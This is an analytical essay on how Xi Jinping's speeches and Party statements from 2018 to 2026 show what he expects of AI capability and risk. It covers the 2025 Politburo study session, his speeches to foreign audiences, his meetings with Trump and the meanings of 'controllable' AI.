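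The later years add little. In November 2021 the Politburo called for better governance of biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI safety (人工智能安全). Yang credits the demand to Xi, but it came from a meeting of the whole Politburo, so it is safer to attribute it to the Party. It shows that AI had joined a short list of official security concerns a year before ChatGPT. In October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT's release, the report Xi delivered to the Party Congress named AI as one of seven "new growth engines", along with new energy and environmental protection.

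### Where he stood on the four levels

Before ChatGPT, Xi seemed to expect AI to be a general-purpose technology on the scale of steam or electricity, the second of the four levels. He told the Politburo that AI would bring "a comprehensive leap ahead in productivity" and was already affecting the structure of international politics. He also treated the speed of China's progress in AI as a test of whether the country would catch or miss an industrial revolution. Expecting only an industrial tool, the first level, would not explain these remarks. In April 2018 he told a foreign audience that the revolution as a whole posed "unprecedented challenges" (前所未有的挑战), seven years before he called the risks of AI unprecedented.

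Nothing in his wording clearly supports the third level, machines that match people at nearly all mental work. The 2018 readout mentions cooperation between humans and machines twice, and even in the fuller version he expects AI to change the structure of employment, as steam and electricity did. The absence of a remark about human-level AI is only weak evidence, because the readout apparently left out a reference to the possible ruin of humanity and could have left out such a remark too.

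The Hawking quotation is the only evidence for the fourth level. It only slightly raises the chance that Xi privately took superhuman AI seriously in 2018, because the safety research, laws and warning mechanism he asked for would also make sense for less capable AI. In the same speech, he told officials to spread AI through every industry in the country.

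## What changed in his domestic speeches after ChatGPT?

For more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the best-known official Chinese statements on AI came from Party meetings and committees, though reports often credit them to Xi. He leads those bodies and could reject wording he disliked, so the statements show what he would approve. They are weaker evidence of what he thought than his speech of 25 April 2025, when the Politburo studied AI for the second time.

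### Party statements, 2023–2024

The readout of the Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023 included the sentence 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. It tells officials to take the development of 通用人工智能 seriously, foster an environment for innovation, and take risk prevention seriously. The words 会议指出 ("the meeting pointed out"), which GovAI also prints, introduce the sentence, so it is a collective statement and not a quotation from Xi.

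The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI and linked the sentence to ChatGPT. The link is very plausible, since ChatGPT was five months old and the term was new to Politburo readouts. The translation is less certain because the term has two meanings. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies, quoted the sentence and defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition requires more than the ability to handle many tasks, but it doesn't use human ability as the standard.

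Beijing's city government published two plans within weeks. It wanted to pool and subsidize computing power for teams building large models, collect better training data, and have outside bodies test the results. It also wanted research on making models follow human intentions and on other possible routes to general AI. Most of this amounts to catching up with ChatGPT, which suggests the officials closest to the Politburo read the sentence mainly as an instruction about large language models.

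A month later, on 30 May 2023, Xi chaired the first meeting of the National Security Commission's new term. The Chinese readout separates his words from the meeting's. In the part attributed to his speech, he asks officials to recognize how complex and severe the security situation is and to modernize the security system, but he doesn't mention AI. AI comes at the end, in one of five tasks listed after the words 会议强调 ("the meeting stressed"). Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) translates the item as improving "the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence".

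GovAI attributes the meeting's words to Xi, saying he called for "a raised level of AI safety governance". It also leaves out the reference to data and uses "safety", though "security" is the better translation for a meeting on national security.

*AI in China* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by the Christian Science Monitor, made the meeting sound more focused on AI than it was. It put the meeting's call to prepare for "dangerous storms" alongside a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, whose signers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the call was about national security in general, and the statement came out on the day of the meeting, too late to have shaped its agenda.

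The report also cites the *Beijing Youth Daily* for a sentence on assessing potential risks, safeguarding the people's interests and national security, and keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. The sentence is not in Xinhua's readout of the meeting, but it matches one from Xi's 2018 speech almost phrase for phrase. Probably the newspaper was recalling the 2018 speech and the Associated Press mistook the old sentence for a new one.

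In June 2024, Xi spoke about AI in his own name at a national science conference. *Qiushi* printed the speech at the end of March 2025, less than four weeks before the second AI study session. Xi mentions AI three times in the speech. He says that the AI and chip industries are flourishing, and he lists AI among six fields where innovation should speed up. He says that innovation has entered a period of unprecedented (前所未有) intensity, in which AI, quantum technology and biotechnology are emerging together and setting off a chain of changes.

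The dangers he names in the speech are foreign control of core technologies, too few top scientists, and rivalry between great powers. He doesn't warn about AI itself or suggest that it differs in kind from the other two technologies. The speech covered science as a whole, so he had no special reason to dwell on AI. But the text is under his name and dates from a year and a half after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had convinced him that machines would soon outthink people, he would probably have done more than include AI in three lists.

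Less than a month later, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a type of meeting that usually deals with economic reform. The *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), adopted on 18 July, runs to about 50 pages. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counts four mentions of AI in it. The Committee lists AI among strategic industries and subjects for international cooperation and, in a section on cyberspace and public opinion, asks for better management of generative AI. It also promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (建立人工智能安全监管制度).

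Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy quoted in Bit Wise, called this the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) similarly concluded that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. Both readings are reasonable, but the first half of the same sentence is about cybersecurity, and the Chinese text uses 安全 in both halves. The Committee may have been thinking of hackers as much as of AI that misbehaves on its own.

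The words are again the Party's, not Xi's. He published a separate explanation of the resolution, and in the passage Bit Wise quotes, he complains that China still relies too heavily on core technologies that others control.

### The study session of 25 April 2025

The Politburo had never before held a second study session on the same science or technology topic, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. In 1986 he helped found an institute that Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes as China's first devoted to AI. He later started a national contest for driverless vehicles. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, and Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, notes that he has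 rarely discussed large models in public.

Helen Toner, in DigiChina's forum on the session, sees the choice of Zheng as further evidence that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems. ChinaTalk draws nearly the opposite lesson, pointing out that both experts who have lectured the Politburo on AI have spoken about its dangers. It compares Xi's chosen experts to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent scientists who warn about advanced AI. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and said that people have used technology to "cause disasters for humanity". He has also named three great challenges for the field, the last being to give machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situations and behaviors".

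Zheng has therefore thought about machines that resemble people, and he may have discussed them with the Politburo, but the lecture isn't public. The comparison with Hinton seems too strong, since the double-edged sword is a common metaphor that Xi apparently used in 2018. An expert on robots and driverless cars also suited a session about applying AI.

CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* prints the readout in Chinese and English. It reports Xi's remarks after the lecture in six paragraphs, in this order:

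1. AI is a strategic technology that is profoundly changing how people work and live. China has made great progress but is still weak in basic theory and core technologies.
2. To take the lead, China needs breakthroughs in theory, high-end chips and basic software. It should also use AI to change how scientists do research.
3. China has plenty of data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. Companies should lead innovation, and the state should coordinate the building of computing infrastructure.
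4. The government should help through tax, procurement and intellectual property policy, teach AI at every stage of schooling, and support researchers' careers.
5. AI brings new risks, which call for laws, ethical rules and warning systems.
6. AI can benefit all of humanity, and China should help poorer countries build their capacity and work towards shared global rules.

Xi also demanded self-reliance in core technologies in 2018, but the 2025 readout names chips and software. He wanted China to concentrate on mastering both and to build a hardware and software system for AI that is 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable"). "Controllable" here means free from reliance on foreign suppliers. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* gives the same interpretation and calls the priorities "not-so-new". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the passage as a direct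 response to US policy, because China's leaders probably regard falling behind in AI as a threat to the country's survival.

The other main theme, which appears in the headline, is 突出应用导向, translated by CSET as "be strongly oriented toward applications". Xi had already said in 2018 that demand should guide AI research. ChinaTalk observes that the idea was now much more prominent, and thinks it implies spreading existing technology more than inventing new kinds. In the forum, independent researcher Kristy Loke goes further, arguing that Beijing believes it can win its competition with the United States through the adoption of AI, without a race to "elusive" AGI. Loke connects this to the "Four Orientations", a slogan Xi introduced in 2020, and interprets the slogan as making economic value the guide for research.

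The slogan supports Loke's argument less than the headline does. In his June 2024 speech, Xi listed the frontier of world science first among the four orientations, ahead of the economy, the country's major needs, and people's lives and health. The readout also mentions the need for breakthroughs in basic theory before it turns to industry. Applications were clearly a priority in 2025, but this doesn't rule out an interest in much more capable systems. ChinaTalk notes that a push for general intelligence would probably also require national planning of computing power and data. It concludes that the session left the question of an AGI race as ambiguous as before.

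Xi's sentence about science suggests higher expectations than anything else in the readout. He wants AI to "lead the transformation of scientific research paradigms" and speed up breakthroughs in every field. In 2018 he called AI a resource for China's leap in science and technology but did not say it would change how research is done. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute connects the phrase with the "paradigm shifts" that American AI executives talk about, and infers that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI if it is useful and reasonably safe. But Xi was talking about paradigms of scientific research, not a new kind of AI. A leader could expect this much from programs that predict the shapes of proteins, without supposing that machines will replace scientists.

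Xi had already asked for company-led cooperation with universities and research institutes in June 2024, so in 2025 he was applying an existing policy to AI. Geopolitechs instead describes 2025 as the first time the leadership explicitly backed company-led innovation.

### The "unprecedented risks" sentence

The fifth paragraph opens with the sentence that drew the most attention abroad:

> 人工智能带来前所未有发展机遇，也带来前所未遇风险挑战。

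A literal translation would be "AI brings opportunities for development that have never existed before, and also risks and challenges that nobody has met before." The Chinese describes the opportunities as 前所未有, the usual word for "unprecedented", which ends with the character for "exist" (有). It describes the risks and challenges as 前所未遇, which ends with the character for "meet" or "encounter" (遇). Xinhua's 27 April translation used "unprecedented" for both. Its *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), published two days later, kept "unprecedented" for the opportunities but used "risks and challenges not seen before" for the second phrase.

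The different endings may be only a matter of style, because formal Chinese favours matched phrases that vary by a character. If they do differ in meaning, the opportunities are new in the world, while the risks are new to the people who have to deal with them. Neither word indicates how large the risks are or where they come from, so the phrase could cover a new kind of fraud as well as a machine that resisted its operators.

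Xi also uses "unprecedented" (前所未有) freely about technology. In 2018 he applied it to the challenges of the whole technological revolution, and in June 2024 to the pace of innovation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in the forum, calls the 2025 sentence Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". That is fair for the officially published record. But if the longer text of Xi's 2018 speech is genuine, he had already said something more alarming to the Politburo by quoting Hawking on powerful AI.

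In the rest of the paragraph, Xi tells officials to hurry (加紧) with laws, policies, ethical standards and rules for applications. He also wants a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) to ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable. AI Safety in China describes this as one of the most specific treatments of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to then.

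ChinaTalk suggests that the idea of a warning system came from scientists who worry about catastrophe. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, circulated documents at a summit in Paris earlier in 2025. One of its stated aims was to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. If Xi's drafters took the phrase from the association, that would suggest such fears had reached him.

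It could also have come from ordinary emergency planning, since governments monitor, warn and respond in the same way for floods and epidemics. At its May 2023 meeting, the National Security Commission had approved a document on monitoring and early warning for national security risks of all kinds. In the forum, Wagner and Zhou find similar mechanisms in the national emergency response plan, which the government revised in February 2025.

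The ordinary source seems at least as likely, because the readout doesn't include any specific risks. Still, the phrase implies that AI could cause an emergency, and a leader who thought of AI only as better factory software would have little reason to use that phrase.

### The 2018 and 2025 readouts compared

The table sets the 2025 readout against DigiChina's translation of the one from 2018.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
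|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | AI as a "strategic technology" leading a revolution in science and industry | The same |
| | Weaknesses in theory and core technology | The same, now with chips and software named |
| | Data and a large market as China's strengths | The same, plus a complete industrial system |
| | "Secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same three words in Chinese |
| **Added** | No counterpart | "Unprecedented" opportunities and risks |
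| | No counterpart | Monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| | No counterpart | AI to change how scientists do research |
| | No counterpart | Help for poorer countries and shared global rules |
| **Dropped** | The "lead goose" and the "no man's land" of research | No counterpart |
| | A list of AI's characteristics, including "autonomous operation" | No counterpart |
| | AI for policing and government decisions | No counterpart |
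| | National security, in the passage on risk | No counterpart |
| **AGI** | Absent | Absent |

In the 2025 readout of Xi's remarks, risk has its own paragraph and the instructions are more concrete than in 2018. Wagner and Zhou stress that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in such a document. The length of the discussion changed less. Each readout has two sentences on risk, which in English translation run to about 75 words in 2018, at the end of a passage on public services, and about 65 in 2025. Because the 2025 readout is about a third shorter overall, risk takes up a slightly larger share of it.

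The 2025 readout covers AI's abilities in less detail than the 2018 one, even though AI systems could by then write software and hold long conversations. It has no equivalent of the 2018 list of AI's characteristics, and describes AI's effects on work, industry and research but not the abilities that produce them.

The absence of AGI from Xi's published remarks is a little more informative in 2025 than in 2018, because by then the Party had approved a term for it. The Politburo had used 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) in 2023, and the Central Committee had written about generative AI in 2024. Repeating the Politburo's sentence would have been the easiest way for Xi to direct officials towards human-level AI. He may have repeated it in unpublished remarks, but its absence from the published ones makes it harder to read the Politburo's sentence as the start of a campaign for AGI under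 his name.

### A new view of AI, or a response to events?

Xi's language may have changed because he came to expect more capable machines. He may also have been responding to ChatGPT, to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and to US limits on selling advanced chips to China. These explanations overlap, since ChatGPT could have raised his expectations.

Events explain most of the 2025 speech. The US controls, which had been in force for more than two years, are enough to explain the passage on chips and software. DeepSeek probably explains the timing. It released its most impressive models in December 2024 and January 2025, and ChinaTalk calculates that a session planned in January, with the usual few months of preparation, would fall in April. ChinaTalk also notes that both AI sessions came about two and a half years after a famous foreign success. The first followed the 2016 victory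 of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the second followed ChatGPT. The speech's emphasis on applications also fits DeepSeek's release, because once China had a strong model of its own, the obvious next task was to get people to use it.

The risk passage is harder to explain this way. Chip controls gave Xi a reason to speed up AI development but not to regulate it. DeepSeek's success can't have prompted the concern about risk, because the Central Committee had promised AI safety oversight about six months earlier. ChatGPT is a better candidate, since the Politburo's first call to prevent the risks of 通用人工智能 came within months of its release. But a government could worry about a chatbot that millions of people use without expecting it to become superhuman. It might fear forbidden political content, fraud or leaked data, and most Chinese AI regulation up to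 then dealt with such problems.

Some of Xi's words do suggest that his expectations had risen. On 29 April 2025, four days after the study session, he visited a centre for companies working on large models. According to Xinhua's *Xi inspects AI industry in Shanghai, calling for its development* (2025), he said that AI was "evolving rapidly and entering a phase of explosive growth". The visit was the clearest sign in these months that he was thinking about large models in particular, which the study session's readout had not mentioned.

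But "explosive growth" describes how fast AI is developing, not where it will end. Someone who expected AI to spread through the economy as electricity did, only faster, could also have used the phrase. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had called AI's development "explosive" in *Qiushi* two weeks earlier, so the word was already circulating among senior officials.

A remark Xi made long before ChatGPT is more explicit about AI's capabilities than anything in the April 2025 readout. According to an article about the Shanghai visit on the Chinese site zgm.cn (2025), he told China's science academies in 2014 that some AI robots "already have a considerable degree of autonomous thinking and learning ability" (已具有相当程度的自主思维和学习能力). He added that there were many other new technologies like this and that China should plan for them. His comments on AI therefore go back at least four years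 before the first study session, to a time when machines could barely hold a conversation.

Events therefore explain the changes after ChatGPT better than a new view of what AI will eventually be able to do. Xi had probably come to think that AI was arriving sooner and that its risks needed more preparation than he had publicly asked for in 2018. He could have held both views while still expecting the second level, a technology on the scale of steam or electricity, rather than the third, human-level AI.

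## What does he tell foreign audiences about AI?

Six weeks before the Politburo studied AI in October 2018, Xi wrote to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai. His letter, dated 17 September, welcomed AI as a new source of growth that was changing how people live and work. Though only a few sentences long, it also listed five areas in which AI raised new problems (新课题) for countries to work on together: law, security, employment, ethics and government. Since then, his remarks to foreign audiences have mostly been about growth and who will share in it.

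### Letters and summits before ChatGPT

In July 2018 Xi spoke to business leaders in Johannesburg at a summit of BRICS, then a group of five large emerging economies. He listed four technologies, with AI first, followed by big data, quantum information and biotechnology, and expected the new technological revolution to bring "earth-shaking" (翻天覆地) changes to global development and daily life. But he was describing the effect of a whole wave of technology, and someone who thought of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity could easily have said the same.

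On 16 May 2019 he sent letters to two conferences. The first went to a Beijing conference on AI and education that China organized with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. He wrote that AI was bringing humanity into an "intelligent age" (智能时代) of human-machine collaboration, cross-sector integration, and joint creation and sharing. In the second letter, to the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, he predicted that AI would have major and far-reaching effects on economies, societies and global governance.

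The phrases that explain "intelligent age" are about cooperation, although the term itself sounds like a forecast about machines. Xi used the same three phrases in Shanghai in July 2026, in a list of technologies that he said were "unleashing enormous power". This part of his description had hardly changed since 2019, even though AI had gone from transcribing speech to writing software, so it is a poor guide to whether his expectations rose.

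In November 2020 he told the G20, a group of major economies, that China supported more dialogue on AI. He proposed a special meeting to put into practice the AI principles the group had adopted the year before.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi's remarks to foreign audiences about AI risk became more specific in 2023. At a BRICS summit in Johannesburg that August, he called AI a new area of human development and asked members to guard against its risks together. He wanted the technology to become more secure, reliable, controllable and fair. The first three terms come from his 2018 formula, and he added fairness, which suited an audience of developing countries.

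On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. He gave it only a sentence or so in a long speech about trade, railways and green energy. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published the initiative's text the same day.

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a government document, but Xi describes it as his own proposal. In Shanghai he listed what China had done "since I proposed" it, including a UN resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity.

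The initiative covers all the main themes of his later speeches abroad. It calls for a greater voice for developing countries. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains, an obvious reference to the US government, which had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before. It also calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to keep it always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

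Two of its statements sound like the fourth level of expectation, systems beyond humans that might escape control. The first is that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee (难以预知), and the second is that governing AI "bears on the fate of all humanity" (攸关全人类命运). The second is less striking in Chinese than in English, because 命运 ("fate") is also in Xi's main diplomatic slogan, the "community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体), which officials apply to topics from trade to epidemics.

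The request for AI that people can explain and predict is more informative, because it shows that the drafters were thinking about how such systems behave as well as who owns them. They evidently knew that engineers often can't say why a large model gives a particular answer. But the same problem arises in ordinary uses of AI, such as approving bank loans.

### Who gets to use AI

In November 2024 Xi attended two summits in South America, the first in Lima for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that deals mainly with trade. In *Address by Chinese President Xi Jinping at 31st APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*, Xi (2024) asked members to cooperate on AI, quantum information and health, and to keep innovation open and free of discrimination. On the same day he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

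Two days later, at the G20 in Rio de Janeiro, he said that AI should benefit everyone and not become a "game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (富国和富人的游戏). This is probably his most memorable line on AI from those years. It concerns how AI is distributed, and he could have made the same complaint about vaccines.

China's main proposal for spreading the benefits of AI came from Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, rather than from Xi. Li opened the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the government's behalf (Geopolitechs, 2025). He also said that people should harness and control AI however the technology evolves. This is more forward-looking than most official statements because it allows for AI that is harder to control than today's. The remark is Li's, though Xi is unlikely to have disagreed with it.

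Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025, at the APEC meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that Xi "proposed establishing" the organization there, although Li had proposed it three months earlier. In the speech, Xi said that AI was "opening new horizons for humanity" (Xi, 2025, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*). As he had told the Politburo in April, he said AI should develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. He hoped that WAICO would supply public goods, meaning AI resources that any country could use. In the bilingual edition, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), he also promises to advance a project on AI for health care.

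By July 2026 WAICO existed, and Xi presented it in Shanghai as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning the world's poorer countries. He also announced what China would give developing countries over five years:

- 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars
- AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League
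- access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

These are sensible offers to governments that want to use existing AI. Xi did not mention giving WAICO the power to inspect the most advanced laboratories or limit what they build, which a leader mainly worried about superhuman machines might have wanted. But China also had other reasons to avoid such powers, since inspectors would have wanted to visit Chinese laboratories too, and new international bodies usually start with what members will accept. WAICO's design is therefore better evidence of Xi's diplomatic aims than of the AI capabilities he expects.

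### Three meetings with Trump in 2026

Xi met Donald Trump in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), they discussed AI regulation at the first meeting. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. Neither account quotes Xi on the subject.

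According to Xinhua's Chinese readout of the talks at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States were both major AI powers, which competed but could cooperate even more. He said they should each play to their strengths instead of putting up defences against each other (相互设防). He wanted the two governments to keep discussing AI's risks and benefits, to prevent misuse and malicious use together, and to "maintain human control over AI technology" (保持人类对人工智能技术的管控). The readout attributes the most sweeping remark about AI to Trump, who said that it concerned the future of humanity.

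According to a White House fact sheet published the day after the talks, the two sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's new preferred term, to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, and to open a channel for handling incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the news of the channel to both governments but the agreement on the term only to the White House, so the term may not reflect what Xi expects.

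Reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the term on 26 September. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that China attaches importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term". In its Chinese answer, the ministry calls the term 美方的提法, the American side's *tifa*, or set phrase. Saying that China respects the American phrase is a polite way of not adopting it. The spokesperson left room for a later change, saying that the technology was still advancing and that the parties could seek consensus as it did.

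Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, including simple chatbots. Even if Xi had accepted the term, he would not have been agreeing that any machine exceeds the best humans across most tasks, or ever will.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure the technology "always remains under human control". Xinhua was still using the term "artificial intelligence" eight weeks after the White House announced the new term.

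The American accounts of that day add less than they seem to. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper's version of a Reuters report. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests the two leaders were further apart than Trump implied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's sentence is broader and doesn't mention the military. Bessent may have been describing a separate part of the conversation or giving a narrower version of the same remark.

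### What the recurring themes reveal about capability

Xi returns to four themes abroad: growth, the gap between rich and poor countries, opposition to American restrictions, and human control.

Growth is the most common theme. It shows that he thinks AI matters a great deal to the economy, which puts him at the second level of expectation, where AI is a technology like steam or electricity. The next two themes, falling behind and being cut off, add little to this, because a country can fall behind without any valuable technology, or resent being cut off from it. In Shanghai he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and in Washington he objected to mutual defences. Both remarks make sense if he wants Chinese companies to be able to buy the best chips, whatever he thinks those chips will eventually make possible.

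Human control is the only one of the four that concerns what a machine might do. The phrase implies that AI can act with some independence, and "always" implies that control has to last as the technology improves. This is only weak evidence that he takes the higher levels seriously, because a self-driving lorry or an automated weapon also acts without a person deciding each step. The wording was also already in the 2023 initiative, and by November 2026 it was close to a set phrase.

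His Politburo readouts of 2018 and 2025 say AI should be "controllable" but don't specify who should control it. The foreign texts of 2023 and 2026 say humans should. The simpler explanation for the difference is that Chinese officials don't need to be told who is in charge, and "controlled by the Party" would persuade few governments abroad, though he could also see the problem differently when he talks to foreigners.

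### Two speeches on AI, four months apart

Xi gave two APEC speeches in Shenzhen in November 2026. He gave the first, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), to business leaders on the 18th. In it, he praised the region for producing large AI models "in large numbers" and asked for deeper cooperation on AI. He also described China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, driverless cars and delivery drones.

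In the second, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC*, given to heads of government on the 19th, Xi (2026) called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He wanted to "encourage the broad application of AI" so that industries could modernize.

The complete Chinese text of the second speech contains no warning about AI. Xi mentions AI twice, both times in the paragraph on innovation. He doesn't use the word for risk (风险) or any word for controlling a technology. The word 安全 ("safety" or "security") appears twice, once about moving data across borders and once about energy and food. His examples of "constantly emerging global challenges" are energy, food, corruption, the environment and ageing populations.

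In Shanghai four months earlier, he had warned of misuse and of losing control of AI, and had asked for the same monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems he requested from the Politburo in 2025. The table compares the two speeches with his remarks to Trump on the day of the second speech.

| | AI conference, Shanghai, 17 July | APEC leaders, Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump, Shenzhen, 19 November |
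|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of text** | Full speech | Full speech | Readout |
| **Growth** | AI as a "new engine" | AI as one of the "engines" | Not mentioned with AI |
| **Dangers** | "Inherent and secondary risks", misuse, loss of control | None | "Safety risks" |
| **Human control** | "Always under human control" | Not mentioned | "Always remains under human control" |

Xi asked for human control in his meeting with Trump (third column) on the same day that he left it out of his speech. This rules out the possibility that he had stopped worrying about AI between July and November, but not that the Shanghai warnings had been for show.

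A difference in audience doesn't fully explain the omission either. Trump had come to Shenzhen for the APEC meeting, so he was in the intended audience for both statements. Thailand is an APEC member, and its prime minister had spoken at the Shanghai conference, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The occasion explains more. APEC is about trade, and as host Xi was promoting a free-trade area, better transport links and smoother customs. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua feature published three days before the leaders met, shows how officials wanted people to see the event. It quotes Xi's advice in Gyeongju to "fully harness new technologies" and describes an AI system that helps Malaysian farmers predict the growth of their durians. The World AI Conference has a tradition of discussing AI's dangers. At the 2025 conference, Geoffrey Hinton asked how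 people can survive without being overtaken by the systems they create. A speech that ignored those dangers would have seemed odd there, but few people at APEC would have noticed the omission.

Xi could have included a warning despite the forum's focus on trade, since he had asked for safe AI at APEC the year before. But that earlier speech, in Gyeongju, discussed new technology at some length, while the Shenzhen speech had to cover a whole programme for the region and had two sentences on AI.

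Xi's silence about risk at APEC is therefore almost useless as evidence of what he believes. He left out a concern that he raised with Trump the same day, and he may have left it out at other economic summits. A yearly count of his warnings would also be misleading, because it would depend heavily on which conferences he attended. The readout of the Trump meeting doesn't mention loss of control, but this means little, because the Foreign Ministry's summary of the Shanghai speech also left out that line, although he had said it in public that morning.

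The same caution applies to the warnings. Human control is easy to ask Trump for because it sounds responsible, few people oppose it in principle, and the wording Xinhua published doesn't require China to stop or slow any project. It also gives the two governments something to discuss besides chips and Taiwan. Xi could have raised human control for those reasons alone.

But he also raises his concern about control at home. He told the Politburo that AI must be controllable in 2018, when few governments abroad were asking China about AI safety. In January 2026, according to the text that *Qiushi* printed in June, he warned the Politburo about future technologies getting out of control. Chinese officials know that foreigners read such texts, but these remarks still make it unlikely that he invented the worry to please foreign audiences.

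His remarks at home and to foreign audiences differ most clearly on dependence on other countries. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to master high-end chips and build an AI system that didn't rely on foreign suppliers. In Shanghai he urged the world to embrace "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The two positions are compatible, since a country can share its own models while trying not to depend on anyone else's chips. But someone who read only his speeches to foreign audiences would miss how much he wants China to be able to develop AI alone.

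## What does he mean by "controllable" AI and "loss of control"?

In an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, Xi used the word 可控 ("controllable") in two senses. He wanted chips and software that were 自主可控, independent of foreign suppliers, and AI that was 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". In DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to politics, cybersecurity, a preference for domestic technology or human control of a machine. Only the last of these has much to do with how capable Xi expects AI to become.

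### Four meanings of one word

Two of the meanings appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as non-binding guidance from two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, with contributions from leading laboratories, universities and companies. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, prints the framework's main passages on control in Chinese and English. Another meaning appears in the Chair's Statement that the Chinese hosts issued at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

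| Meaning | Phrase | Whose words | Clue in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of a machine | 技术演进安全、可靠、可控: technology that "evolves in a safe, reliable, and controllable manner" | Framework 2.0 | The same sentence goes on to mention human control |
| Party control of content | 生成内容的可控性、合规性: the "controllability" and "compliance" of generated content | Framework 2.0 | The noun is "content", and "compliance" stands next to it |
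| Security against attack | 数据可管、可控、可追溯: data that people can manage, control and trace | Chair's Statement | The noun is "data", just after a call to protect data security |
| Independence from suppliers | 自主可控: "autonomous and controllable" | Xi, April 2025 | 自主 ("autonomous") comes first, and the subject is chips and software |

The phrase about content comes from a passage on guardrails, the filters that check what people type into a large model and what it produces. One sentence in that passage covers both security filters, which stop attacks and data leaks, and censorship filters, which stop output that breaks the rules. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

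A system can be controllable in one sense but not in another. A chatbot that writes a banned political joke because its user asked for one is under human control but not under the Party's. A Chinese model that runs on American chips might never write anything banned, but it would still depend on foreign technology.

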